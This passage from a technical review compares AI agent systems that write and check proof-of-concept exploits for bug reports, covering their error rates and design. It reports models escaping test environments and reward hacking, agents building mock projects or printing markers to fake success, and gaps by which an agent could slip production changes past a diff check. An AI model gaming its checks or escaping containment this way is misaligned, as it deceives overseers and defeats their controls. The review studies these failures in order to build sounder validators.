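The fixed program can itself be unrealistic. OSS-Fuzz and the AI Cyber Challenge feed inputs to the code through harnesses, small test programs that may call one part of a library directly. The SQLite harness in Theori's practice round ran any database query the agent wrote. A crash from such a query is serious if strangers can send queries to the database, and much less so if only its owner can. Glazunov and Brand also pointed out that isolated tests leave out much of what a security researcher has to work out, including how much control an attacker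 has over a large system. A crash detector has no access to that information.

### Keeping the agent out of the check

All these checks are reliable only if the agent cannot alter them. An agent with full control of the test machine could edit the log, replace the program, read the secret straight from the disk or print a copied sanitizer report. PoC-Gym's exit code and marker were weak evidence for a similar reason.

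CyberGym's arrangement is safer because the agent submits a file and a separate server runs it. The server also keeps the patched version where the agent can't access it. AgentBug-Smith cannot separate the agent from the test environment as fully, because its agent may revise the environment along with the test. This lets the agent correct mistakes, such as an environment that loads an installed copy of a package instead of the source code under test, but it also gives the agent some control over the conditions of its own test. A final run in an environment that someone else has inspected would be stronger evidence.

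The separation must also withstand an agent that attacks it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that models from OpenAI's 5.6 series escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into part of a major online AI code repository. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident and says it has worked to reduce the model's tendency toward reward hacking. Such training may make attacks on a checker less common, but a validator's operator still has to keep the secrets, the patched builds and the program that gives the verdict on a machine the agent cannot reach.

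## Separate agents that fact-check the report and re-run the proof

A crash detector cannot catch a bug report that misstates a rule of the programming language, or a PoC that works only with settings nobody uses. A language model can sometimes catch both, but PoVSmith's results showed how badly an agent can judge tests it wrote itself. Several research groups have therefore used one agent to write the PoC and another to decide whether to accept it.

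The most complete example is ANYPoC, which Zhao and colleagues presented in April 2026. It passes each bug report through an analyzer, then a generator, then a checker. All three are agents that can search the code, edit files and run commands, and any of them can reject the report.

### Checking the claims in the report

The analyzer identifies the bug's alleged cause and consequence and the evidence a PoC would have to show, then decides whether the report is correct. One false report concerned Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The report claimed that Wasmtime could call a Rust function to copy zero bytes from a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, and that this was undefined behavior, meaning that Rust does not guarantee what the program does next.

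The analyzer found the call in Wasmtime's code, with the arguments given in the report. It then looked up the function in two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed between them, and rejected the report.

Running the code would probably not have settled this case. Copying zero bytes usually has no visible effect whether or not the language allows it, so a PoC could have run the same way under either rule. An agent trying to prove the bug could have presented that run as a demonstration. The report was wrong about Rust, and the analyzer found the error by reading.

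Rejecting a report at this point also avoids the work of writing a PoC, which can take many rounds of building and debugging for a large program. If the analyzer accepts the report, it passes a summary of its findings to the generator.

### Writing the proof and running it twice

The generator's first instruction is to experiment until a PoC triggers the bug, then to save a minimal version in a separate folder. In a run on FFmpeg, a toolkit for audio and video, the generator built the program, wrote a script that creates a malformed media file, and examined FFmpeg with a debugger and Valgrind, a tool that reports memory misuse.

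When the generator stops, ANYPoC instructs it to run the finished PoC again and save the output as evidence. This guards against agents that finish without a proper run. In the FFmpeg case, the second run confirmed 11 errors involving uninitialized memory.

The generator can stop during either step if it concludes that the report is wrong or that the available environment does not allow a PoC. It then writes a short explanation, and ANYPoC drops the report.

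### The checker's own run

The checker starts without the generator's reasoning. It reads the bug report, the PoC and the saved evidence, and states what signal a successful run should produce, such as a sanitizer error or a difference between two outputs. It then copies the PoC into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that signal in the new output. It is instructed to trust its own run over the generator's claims.

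Stating the expected signal in advance helps because almost any output can look like evidence afterwards. A checker that had first written "a file appears outside the chosen folder" would be less likely to accept the error messages that were treated as proof in PoC-Gym's Hutool PoC. The safeguard still depends on choosing the right signal, since a misleading one, such as the version number in PoVSmith's Fastjson test, would also appear again in a rerun.

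The two agents are also not fully separate. The checker cannot read the generator's reasoning, but it sees the generator's logs before forming its own view. These logs could sway it, as a supposed expert's opinion swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment. In the main comparison, all the agents within one version of ANYPoC also ran on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes.

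The checker's last task is to decide whether ordinary users or attackers could trigger the bug through normal operation. Re-running the proof helps little with this decision, and a different model may decide differently.

### Notes for later attempts

After each attempt, successful or not, another agent reviews the generator's work and saves notes that may help with later bugs. Without these notes, the generator would have to relearn the build systems and test tools of large programs such as Firefox for every bug. One note explains how to build Firefox's JavaScript engine for debugging, and another how to control the browser without opening a window. Notes on general command-line tools apply to every project.

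The models tended to write notes that were too specific to one bug, so a filtering agent sends those back. Each generator that uses a note rates it from −10 (misleading) to 10 (helpful), and later attempts can correct the note. These ratings are the agents' own assessments, so they are weaker evidence that the notes help than a higher success rate would be.

### The test on real and false reports

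Zhao and colleagues compared ANYPoC with two ordinary coding agents on their 96 real and 96 false bug reports. The ordinary agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex. Each had an ANYPoC counterpart that used the same agent software and model, so any difference in results should come from how ANYPoC organizes the work.

| Agent | Valid PoCs for the 96 real bugs | False reports it failed to reject, of 96 |
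|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 92 |
| ANYPoC with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 14 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 82 |
| ANYPoC with Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 | 4 |

Plain Claude Code rejected only 4 of the false reports and plain Codex only 14, although both could answer that a PoC was impossible. Their invalid PoCs were often isolated toy programs or code that merely restated the suspected flaw.

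An earlier version of the paper tested the same agents on 48 real and 96 false reports, and gives more detail on the real bugs. Claude Code and Codex each submitted invalid PoCs for 22 of the 48 real bugs. The ANYPoC versions submitted one and none, but they gave up on more of the real bugs.

### Who wrote the reports

Part of the 192-report test was easier for ANYPoC than it should have been. A language model wrote half of the reports and people wrote the other half. The model's false reports came from those ANYPoC had already rejected during an earlier search for new bugs, so ANYPoC was likely to reject them again, whatever its general ability.

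The human-written half did not have this problem, so it gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the two halves separately for ANYPoC's false successes and for both Codex systems' valid PoCs.

| | Written by a language model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Valid PoCs from plain Codex | 23 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Valid PoCs from ANYPoC with Codex | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| False reports that ANYPoC with Claude Code failed to reject | 6 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
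| False reports that ANYPoC with Codex failed to reject | 3 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

ANYPoC still rejects more false reports than the plain agents in this comparison. Plain Claude Code rejected only four false reports in the entire test, so it must have accepted at least 44 of the 48 that people wrote. By the same reasoning, plain Codex must have accepted at least 34. ANYPoC accepted eight with Claude Code and one with Codex. The earlier version of the paper included a smaller test with 35 recent user reports that developers had rejected. Plain Claude Code failed to reject 34 of them and plain Codex failed to reject 30, while ANYPoC failed to reject one with Claude Code and none with Codex.

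The figures for valid PoCs are much less convincing. With Codex, ANYPoC proved 12 more of the bugs reported by a language model, but only two more of those reported by people. A difference of two in 48 could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the generator works better from a model's report, which names a location, a condition and a consequence. Selection may be another reason. The language model's real reports came from the same search for new bugs, so ANYPoC had worked on those too. If its earlier PoCs helped people recognize which reports were real, this half of the test would contain more bugs that ANYPoC can prove.

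The third and fourth rows also show that ANYPoC's verdicts can change from one run to the next. It had rejected all 48 of the model's false reports, but when it processed them again, it accepted 6 with Claude Code and 3 with Codex.

### What the extra work costs

In the earlier version of the test, ANYPoC cost $6.47 per report with Claude Code and $3.18 with Codex, while the plain agents cost $2.71 and $1.53. A user could run a plain agent about twice for the price of one ANYPoC run, so ANYPoC might do better simply because it spends more.

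Zhao and colleagues argue that extra computing alone does not improve the plain agents. A simple calculation with the results on false reports supports them. Suppose a user runs plain Claude Code twice on every report and accepts a PoC only if both runs claim success. If the two runs were independent, the number of false reports accepted would still be

96 × (92/96)² ≈ 88.

For plain Codex, the same calculation gives about 70. Two runs of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real numbers would be closer to the original 92 and 82. A second attempt could still help with real bugs by giving the agent another chance to find a working PoC, but someone would have to tell the valid PoC from the invalid one.

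The extra spending also reduces the time developers waste reading invalid PoCs. In the earlier test with Claude Code, ANYPoC produced 13 invalid PoCs instead of 116. The additional cost across all 144 reports works out to a little over $5 for each invalid PoC avoided. If a developer needs even ten minutes to recognize a false proof, that time costs more than $5.

The stored notes seem to contribute less. In the earlier version, Zhao and colleagues switched off the analyzer and ran the Claude Code version on the 48 real bugs with and without the notes. It produced 39 PoCs with them and 36 without, a difference that may be due to chance. The generator used about three notes per bug, and the most frequently used notes covered recurring tasks such as setting up sanitizers.

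This experiment left out the false reports on the grounds that they normally do not reach the generator. In the same version of the test, however, the analyzer rejected only 12 of the 96 false reports, and the other 84 reached the generator. It is still unknown whether the notes help the generator reject false reports or lead it to produce more persuasive false proofs.

### Which agent stopped the false reports

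Across the two versions of ANYPoC in the 192-report test, the analyzer accounted for an average of 71.8 percent of the false reports that the system rejected, the generator for 20.7 percent, and the checker for 7.5 percent. These figures don't measure how the system would perform without the analyzer or without the checker.

This is because the agents work in sequence. If the analyzer rejects a report, the other two agents never receive it. Without the analyzer, those reports would go to the generator, which might reject nearly all of them after trying to trigger the bug, or might write false proofs for many. The percentages would be the same in either case.

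The earlier version of the test suggests that the generator can take over much of the analyzer's work. In that version, the Claude Code version of ANYPoC rejected 84 of 96 false reports. The analyzer stopped 12, the generator 57 and the checker 15. In the later test it rejected 82 of 96, even though the analyzer's average share was far larger. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different reports.

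The checker comes last, so its count is easier to interpret. In the later test, it stopped about 13 false reports and let 18 through. Without it, all else being equal, there would have been about 31 false successes on these reports instead of 18. The count excludes any invalid PoCs for real bugs that the checker stopped and any valid PoCs it wrongly rejected.

By these numbers, the checker caught only about two in five of the false proofs that reached it. That rate is low for an agent that reruns every PoC in a fresh workspace, but two other agents had already removed the easier cases, so the remaining false proofs were probably unusually convincing. A fairer test would give the checker the 92 and 82 false proofs from the plain agents and count how many it accepts.

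The generator's results give a different reason to doubt the value of separate agents. In the earlier test, it rejected 57 of the 84 false reports it received, even though its prompt stated that the analyzer had verified the bug. Plain Claude Code, using the same model, rejected 2 of 96. The generator writes the PoC, so these rejections did not come from an independent judge. Its detailed instructions to experiment first, save a minimal PoC and run it again may explain much of the difference. The analyzer's summary may also have helped by stating what evidence the PoC would need.

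A single agent with the generator's instructions might therefore achieve much of ANYPoC's improvement for less money. An experiment could run the generator on all 192 reports without the analyzer or the checker, then add each separately. This would show how much the division of work contributes.

### Access to the internet

All the tested agents could use the internet, because many PoCs require documentation or additional software packages. This created a risk that an agent would find an existing PoC instead of writing one. The review of the transcripts found no copying, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could hide it inside a complicated script.

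The risk is greater for the human-written reports, since people often discuss them in public. A discussion may include the developers' decision to reject the report, which would reveal the answer. The plain agents had the same access, but ANYPoC's analyzer has more reason to search because its whole task is to check whether the report is correct.

### New bugs in widely used programs

ANYPoC's search for new bugs avoids this problem, because no PoC existed online for bugs that nobody had found. Zhao and colleagues ran it on about 2,700 reports from their simple bug reporter, covering 12 projects, including Firefox, Chromium, the OpenSSL cryptography library and the LLVM compiler framework. The search led to 121 new bugs, roughly one for every 22 reports. Developers have confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92. Eighty of the 121 were in projects with more than a million lines of code.

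Some of these bugs would have been hard to find with a crash detector. In LLVM, a wrong sign in the description of certain Nvidia processors made the compiler produce incorrect code without warning. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, one feature departed from the language standard in a way the official test suite did not cover. ANYPoC also found a memory error in Firefox's handling of fonts, which Mozilla's developers fixed within a day.

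Developers also adopted 46 of the PoCs as regression tests, which a project runs after later changes to check that an old bug has not returned. This is strong evidence that those PoCs were valid, because the developers had to find them useful in their own test systems. The OpenSSL developers asked for several of them.

The search provides less information about ANYPoC's errors. A person reviews the PoCs that ANYPoC accepts, so the number of confirmed bugs does not show how many false proofs that person discarded. The number also excludes the real bugs among the reports that ANYPoC rejected. Developers had not confirmed 13 of the 121 bugs, possibly only because nobody had looked at them yet.

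### Critics that read logs

Other systems also separate the writer from the checker, but their checkers examine different evidence. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVE-Genie about seven months before ANYPoC. CVE-Genie starts from entries in the CVE list, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. "Developer" agents install the vulnerable program, write an exploit and write a script to verify the exploit. "Critic" agents review each step, mainly by reading the developer agents' logs.

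The critics' instructions were based on mistakes that people had seen in trial runs. For example, when an installation failed, the developer agent sometimes built a mock-up of the project and continued with that. A critic could recognize the mock-up from the logs, but the developer agent did not correct fundamental faults like this one even after five rounds of feedback. It corrected small faults after one round. CVE-Genie therefore allows only one round of feedback on the installation.

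In a trial on 32 correctly installed programs, CVE-Genie produced 16 valid exploits, only 3 of which succeeded because of the critic's feedback. This suggests that a separate checker is more useful for rejecting bad proofs than for getting good ones.

The choice of model also made a large difference. When Ullah and colleagues compared several models as critics of exploits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted almost everything. OpenAI's o3 was too strict and rejected correct exploits, partly because of code formatting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often overlooked missing verification. They chose o4-mini as the best compromise. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. ANYPoC's error rates also apply only to the models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

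CVE-Genie runs the exploit again in its final stage, through the verification script. One vulnerability was in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database queries. A query with thousands of nested brackets made the library call itself repeatedly until Python stopped it with a "RecursionError." The first verification script ran the exploit and looked for that word in the output, so an exploit that only printed the word would have passed. After the critic objected, the developer agent wrote a stricter script that checked whether the error came from a particular file in sqlparse.

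If the check succeeds, the script prints a fixed phrase that Ullah and colleagues call a flag. Unlike a planted secret, the flag is available to the agent from the start because the agent writes the script that contains it. Printing the flag therefore shows only that the script's own conditions were met, and the critic has to judge whether those conditions are good enough.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities in this way, at an average of $2.77 each. It records a success once the last critic approves the verification script, so the total depends on how strict that critic is. Its agents could also use security advisories, patches and, in many cases, published exploits, which a validator of new bugs would not have. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a group of agents that revise their reasoning after running code, keep a long-term memory, and succeed in more than 60 percent of exploitation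 tasks. These success rates do not measure how often a system would claim to exploit a flaw that isn't there.

### Comparing the program before and after the attack

In *SmartPoC*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tested their validator on false reports. SmartPoC checks reports about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often control money. They noticed that a model might replace the function under test with a vulnerable version, much as an agent in PoC-Gym wrote its own extraction routine. So before a PoC runs, a program compares it with the list of functions in the real contract and removes any redefinitions.

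SmartPoC then checks whether the attack changed anything. In one example, a contract records who owns each digital token, but a faulty function lets anyone take over any token. A model chooses to observe the recorded owner and adds commands that log it before and after the attack. Ordinary software reads the two values from the log. If they differ, a model decides whether the change is evidence of the reported bug.

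Chen and colleagues created false reports by repairing the flaws in 239 contracts but leaving the descriptions of the flaws unchanged. The following results for the model DeepSeek-R1 separate the PoCs that merely ran from those that SmartPoC accepted after comparing the contract's state.

| Reports | Valid PoCs that ran | Valid PoCs accepted | Invalid PoCs that ran | Invalid PoCs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
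| 139 real flaws from SmartBugs | 120 | 117 | 17 | 2 |
| 428 real flaws from FORGE | 369 | 365 | 26 | 5 |
| 139 repaired contracts from SmartBugs | 0 | 0 | 64 | 1 |
| 100 repaired contracts from FORGE | 0 | 0 | 57 | 1 |

For about half of the repaired contracts, the model wrote a PoC that ran without errors even though the flaw was gone. The state comparison rejected all but two of these 121 PoCs, and only seven of the valid ones. Because the comparison is the last step, the table directly shows the effect of removing it.

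SmartPoC's results were worse on the kind of reports it would receive in practice. Chen and colleagues ran six automated analysis tools on three collections of contracts and gave SmartPoC the serious findings. People then reviewed samples of the findings it confirmed. Between 75 and 80 percent were real, depending on the collection, compared with more than 98 percent of the PoCs it accepted for the known flaws.

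Much of the difference may come from the quality of the reports. One tool wrote extremely short descriptions, and in 14 of the 20 false confirmations of its findings, the model had misunderstood the description. SmartPoC could then observe a real change in the contract and accept it as evidence for the wrong claim. A repaired contract with a clear description of its former flaw is an easier test. ANYPoC's analyzer might catch some of these misunderstandings, but a vague report could also mislead the analyzer, and the checker would then look for the wrong signal.

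### Simulating an attacker

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) does more of the judging before the test. After searching a project for vulnerabilities, it asks Claude Opus 4 to play a remote attacker with a browser but no administrator password or server access. The model has to try several attack routes and record where each one fails, because early trials with a single route often missed real vulnerabilities. It must also identify a victim other than the attacker, which excludes bugs that let people damage only their own data.

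If an attack still seems possible, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a test and the instructions for building an isolated environment to run it in. The test can run for up to 120 seconds and must print a verdict, such as "confirmed" or "not reproduced." If it crashes or fails to build, the model can correct it up to three times.

This final step is less independent than ANYPoC's checker because the code that attempts the attack also reports whether it succeeded, as with PoC-Gym's marker. The isolated environment protects the machine from the test but does not make the verdict more reliable. OpenAnt deletes the test and its environment afterwards, so a developer who doubts the verdict cannot rerun the same PoC.

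The simulated attacker gives OpenAnt a more precise standard of realism than ANYPoC's general question about normal use. A reader can see which powers the attacker has and object if they are wrong for the program. Korda and Evron's evaluation included WordPress, a website system, and OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The attacker's fixed limits suit WordPress but fit OpenSSL much less well, because a real attacker can reach OpenSSL through malformed certificates or network messages that no browser would send.

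## Reviewing proofs against the project's own rules and leaving unproved bugs open

OpenAnt gives its simulated attacker the same limits for every program. Mjolnir, which MacDonald and colleagues presented in November 2026, bases both the attacker's powers and the rules for what counts as a bug on the project under test. It also keeps some findings open when nobody has managed to write a working PoC for them.

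MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir for roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that a computer relies on to start safely. In secure boot, a small program stored permanently in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the piece after it. A bug in the root of trust undermines everything that runs later. If the bug is in the permanent program or the circuit, nobody can repair the chips already made. They evaluated Mjolnir on three open-source projects: Caliptra, for datacenter chips; OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, which checks the other components of a server.

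### Bugs that only the project's rules define

Other parts of a chip send commands to Caliptra through a shared channel called a mailbox, and some commands include an address on the chip's internal bus. In version 2.1.0, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege level or the address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), a public vulnerability record, the flaw affects three commands and allows denial of service, and any further harm depends on how the manufacturer built Caliptra into the chip. MacDonald and colleagues report that the flaw also let callers access memory at addresses they chose.

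A sanitizer would miss this bug because the firmware does not corrupt its own memory. It reads the command correctly and uses the address as written. The operation is wrong only because Caliptra's developers reserved these commands for privileged callers. MacDonald and colleagues describe the attackers as unprivileged callers, while OSV describes a "privileged local attacker." Both may be right if an attacker needs some access to use the mailbox, but less than these commands require. A PoC has to send the command from a particular caller, so its author must know which callers the firmware should refuse.

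Other code looks like a mistake but is deliberate. OpenTitan's startup code checks some values again immediately after a comparison has matched them, and it stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. An attacker can make the chip skip an instruction or flip a bit by physically disturbing it, and these precautions prevent a single such fault from bypassing a security check. An agent that doesn't know this may report the second check as redundant, or fail to notice where one is missing.

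MacDonald and colleagues count a bug as security-relevant if it lets an attacker's input violate one of the project's security objectives, such as the secrecy of its keys, or if the code lacks a countermeasure that the project's threat model requires. The threat model lists the project's trust boundaries, assets and main threats in at most 90 lines. The agents that find, review and prove bugs all receive it, and they can also question a "Project Expert" agent that has surveyed the project's code and documentation.

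### Proofs in unmodified code

Mjolnir's evidence standard requires a PoC to trigger the reported flaw in production code through inputs the attacker controls. The PoC may prepare those inputs and use the project's existing mocks for hardware outside the code under test. It may not change production code or replace the part under test, because the attacker cannot do either. A PoC for the mailbox flaw could send one of the commands to Caliptra's hardware model from a caller without the required privilege, then check whether the firmware refuses it.

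The agent writes the PoC as a test in the project's own test system, using a scratch copy of the code. Tests of chip designs run in a simulator. Mjolnir also saves a script that repeats the last test, so developers can rerun a PoC themselves. OpenAnt does not allow this.

When the agent claims success, an ordinary program compares the scratch copy with the original. This diff check marks the PoC unverified unless the agent changed something, ran at least one test command and changed only test code. It can only downgrade the agent's claim. Whether the test passed doesn't affect the check, because an agent can write a test to pass either when the bug appears or when the program behaves properly.

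The diff check has gaps. It recognizes test files mainly by words such as "test" or "mock" in their paths. Rust programmers often keep tests in the same file as production code, so the check accepts a change to such a file if it deletes nothing and includes a test marker. An agent could add a line of production code alongside a test and still pass the check. Build files also count as test code, so a PoC could disable a security check through a build setting.

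A separate agent, the adversarial reviewer, is supposed to catch these cases. It reads the finding, the PoC writer's explanation, the code changes, and the last test command with its output. It rejects PoCs that alter production code, mock the target, or rely on assertions that pass whether or not the flaw exists. These rules would cover the homemade extraction routine in PoC-Gym's Plexus-archiver case and the Dubbo PoC that printed its marker either way. The reviewer also rejects PoCs that call an internal function directly if the public entry point already filters out the dangerous input.

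This review is in some ways less independent than ANYPoC's checker, because the reviewer sees the writer's explanation and does not rerun the PoC. All the agents in a run also use the same model. But Mjolnir itself supplies the code changes and test output, so the writer cannot invent them.

MacDonald and colleagues do not report how many PoCs the diff check downgraded or the reviewer rejected, and they did not run Mjolnir without these checks. Their results therefore cannot show how many false successes the checks prevented. They describe a verified PoC as "evidence for maintainers, not proof."

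### When the proof fails

When a PoC fails, the reviewer closes the finding only if the attempt uncovered a guard in the code that prevents exploitation. This happened once in Caliptra's Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) firmware, where the attempt revealed a guard that the earlier review had missed. If the test system cannot exercise the flaw, the finding stays open as unverified. Some flaws depend on real hardware, the behavior of the whole chip or a physical attack, none of which the test system can reproduce. For example, a missing defense against physical disturbance can never receive a verified PoC.

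ANYPoC, by contrast, discards a report when its generator gives up. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues for execution more bluntly, advising readers to "hypothesize statically, validate by execution" and dismissing anything else as "noise."

OpenAnt's results show why a failed PoC can be weak evidence against a bug. Korda and Evron tested 190 findings, and OpenAnt reproduced 144 of them. The other 46 included 24 inconclusive tests and 8 that ended in errors, and these 32 failures provide little evidence about the bugs. Only 13 findings were marked "not reproduced" and one "blocked."

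Mjolnir's results allow a more direct comparison, because maintainers judged its open findings both with and without a verified PoC. The table covers the runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The runtime firmware, which handles the mailbox commands, had three runs, and the other targets had one each.

| Target | Open findings | With a verified PoC | Without one | Real bugs among those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
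| Caliptra runtime firmware | 24 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Caliptra MCU firmware | 10 | 8 | 2 | At least 1 |
| OpenTitan firmware and chip design | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenPRoT | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **53** | **44** | **9** | **At least 7** |

Discarding every finding without a PoC would have removed at least seven correct findings and at most two false ones. The numbers are small, but they support keeping findings without a PoC open.

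The same policy would work badly for ANYPoC. In the 192-report test, the Claude Code version rejected 28 real bugs along with 82 false reports. If Zhao and colleagues had left those reports open, developers would have received about three false reports for each real bug. Mjolnir can keep unproved findings because an earlier review has removed most of its candidates.

### How maintainers judged the findings

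Three Caliptra maintainers labeled findings on the runtime firmware without knowing which system or model had produced them. MacDonald and colleagues compared Mjolnir with two versions of it that lacked part of the project context and with single agents that used a general security prompt. The single agents either explored the whole source directory or read one file at a time. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

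| System | Labeled findings that were real bugs | Share | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir | 24 of 24 | 100% | $180.03 |
| Mjolnir without the threat model | 16 of 21 | 76.2% | $162.02 |
| Mjolnir without the Project Expert | 20 of 25 | 80% | $214.57 |
| Single agent, whole directory | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | $3.50 |
| Single agent, whole directory, no threat model | 10 of 15 | 66.7% | $3.79 |
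| Single agent, one file at a time | 9 of 12 sampled | 75% | $4.60 |
| Single agent, one file at a time, no threat model | 9 of 12 sampled | 75% | $4.29 |

With other models, Mjolnir's labeled findings were correct in 10 of 12 cases (Gemini 4 Argon) and 3 of 3 (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

The version of Mjolnir without the threat model provides the strongest evidence for judging proofs by the project's rules. It averaged seven open findings and seven verified PoCs per run, so all 21 of its findings had a verified PoC. The maintainers still judged that five were not bugs. The PoCs for those five had passed both the diff check and the adversarial review, so the code presumably did what they showed, but a PoC cannot establish that the behavior breaks the project's rules. MacDonald and colleagues report that the full version rejects such findings, including documented conventions about trusted callers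 that an agent had mistaken for authentication flaws.

Mjolnir's precision was high, but it reported fewer findings. The single agents that read one file at a time with the threat model averaged 33 findings per run, compared with Mjolnir's 8, and cost a small fraction as much. If the sample of 12 is representative, about 25 of the 33 were correct. Some may have described the same bug, since these agents did not remove duplicates, and a developer would also have had to read about eight false reports and write any PoCs.

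The figure of 24 out of 24 is also less certain than it looks, because the maintainers often disagreed. They agreed on 51 percent of the 56 findings that more than one of them labeled, which is no better than chance by a standard measure of agreement. One maintainer rejected 32 of the 56 and another only 15. The stricter one put more weight on whether an attacker could exploit that flaw alone, while the other put more weight on whether a required countermeasure was missing. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputed cases by consulting the code and the threat model, and ruled 20 of them real bugs.

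Six of Mjolnir's 24 correct findings depended on those rulings. If all six had been rejected, its precision would have been 75 percent, although a stricter standard could have lowered the other systems' scores too. Without any of the disputed findings, Mjolnir is correct on 18 of 18, and the best single agent's precision is 81.8 percent. Mjolnir still leads, but by less and with fewer findings to support the comparison. Even with a written threat model, the project's own maintainers did not share a standard.

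Across all targets and models, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The number of distinct bugs is lower, because a bug found in three runs counts three times. For example, the 24 findings on the runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash represent about 16 distinct bugs.

One false finding in the MCU firmware shows a remaining weakness in the evidence standard. Two maintainers rejected the finding because the real hardware prevents an access that had worked against the mock in the test system. Mjolnir permits the project's own mocks, and this one apparently allowed more than the chip does.

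### Real bugs that reviewers dismissed

The real bugs that Mjolnir closed cannot be identified from labels on open findings, so MacDonald and colleagues ran it on an older release of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 known security-relevant bugs. Developers fixed all 34 after the two tested models' published training cutoffs, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
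|---|---|---|
| Known bugs the auditor agents found | 18 | 19 |
| Dismissed in review | 8 | 2 |
| Still open at the end | 10 | 17 |
| Open with a verified PoC | 8 | 17 |
| Found by the best single agent | 7 | 12 |

Mjolnir found more of the bugs than any single agent using the same model, though each system had only one run per model. But with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its reviewers dismissed 8 of the 18 real bugs its auditors had found. Seven of these false rejections came in the initial review, before any agent had tried to write a PoC, so the rule that a failed PoC does not refute a bug did not apply to them.

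The two reviews treat missing information in opposite ways. If the test system cannot exercise a flaw, the finding stays open. But if the initial reviewer cannot locate a function that the finding depends on, its instructions require it to assume that the function is safe. This removes speculative reports, though it can also cause the reviewer to reject a real bug because a search failed. On the runtime firmware, the initial review closed 71 percent of the findings it received with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody labeled these closed findings, so the number of real bugs among them is unknown.

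The reviewers were especially unreliable on hardening bugs, which are missing precautions such as failing to erase a secret from memory after use. The auditors found three of these with Gemini 3.8 Flash and two with Gemini 4 Argon, and the reviewers dismissed all five. MacDonald and colleagues attribute the two Argon dismissals to the firmware offering no direct way to read the leftover data. But their definition of a security-relevant bug includes missing countermeasures, and they list erasing secrets as an example. The reviewers seem to have asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, a question that also divided the human maintainers.

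The eighth false rejection came in the final review and involved a serious flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could alter firmware after Caliptra verified it but before loading. Caliptra would still report the verified version, hiding the change. The attack requires control of the MCU's firmware and access to unprotected memory. A reviewer could have mistaken these conditions for a reason to call the flaw unexploitable, but MacDonald and colleagues do not explain the verdict.

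Other studies have also found that models dismiss real vulnerabilities when they judge reports by reading code. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave warnings about 1,411 small Java programs, all of them vulnerable, to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent dismissed 314, or 22 percent. It missed about 1 percent of the SQL injections, but 77 percent of the trust-boundary violations and 85 percent of the weak hashing methods. They found that the agent sometimes treated a real vulnerability as a minor departure from good practice, or assumed a protection that did not exist. Mjolnir uses newer language models and has a threat model meant to prevent such mistakes, so these rates may not apply to it.

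Showing the model more code does not necessarily help. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) tested ways of filtering 848 suspected vulnerabilities in add-on packages for agents. When the model saw only the lines around the suspicious code, it kept 90.5 percent of the real vulnerabilities, and 60 percent of what it kept was real. When it saw the whole function, 66.5 percent of what it kept was real, but it kept only 63.5 percent of the real vulnerabilities.

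Model reviewers also sometimes report or accept bugs that do not exist. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models that reviewed isolated pieces of chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Mjolnir's reviewers are told to doubt the reported bug, which may partly explain why they tend to dismiss real bugs instead. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including reviewers assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library that a single test showed did not exist.

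Mjolnir could attempt a PoC before its initial reviewer closes a finding. On the runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, this would require about 3.5 times as many attempts. The search for bugs accounts for $123 of a run's $180 cost, so even if all the later work grew in proportion, a run would cost less than twice as much. The additional attempts could produce more false successes, and they would probably help little with the three hardening bugs if the reviewer still did not count a missing precaution as a bug.

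## What the error rates mean for the people who receive the reports

How likely a developer's PoC is to be valid depends on the validator's error rates and on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that describe real bugs. Half of the 192 reports in Zhao and colleagues' test described real bugs. In their search for new bugs, about 2,700 reports led to 121 bugs, a base rate of 4.5 percent.

### The effect of a low base rate

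Let R be the number of real reports and F the number of false ones. The validator writes a valid PoC for a share v of the real reports and an invalid PoC for a share w of them, and it fails to reject a share f of the false reports. The share of its PoCs that are valid is then

Rv / (Rv + Rw + Ff).

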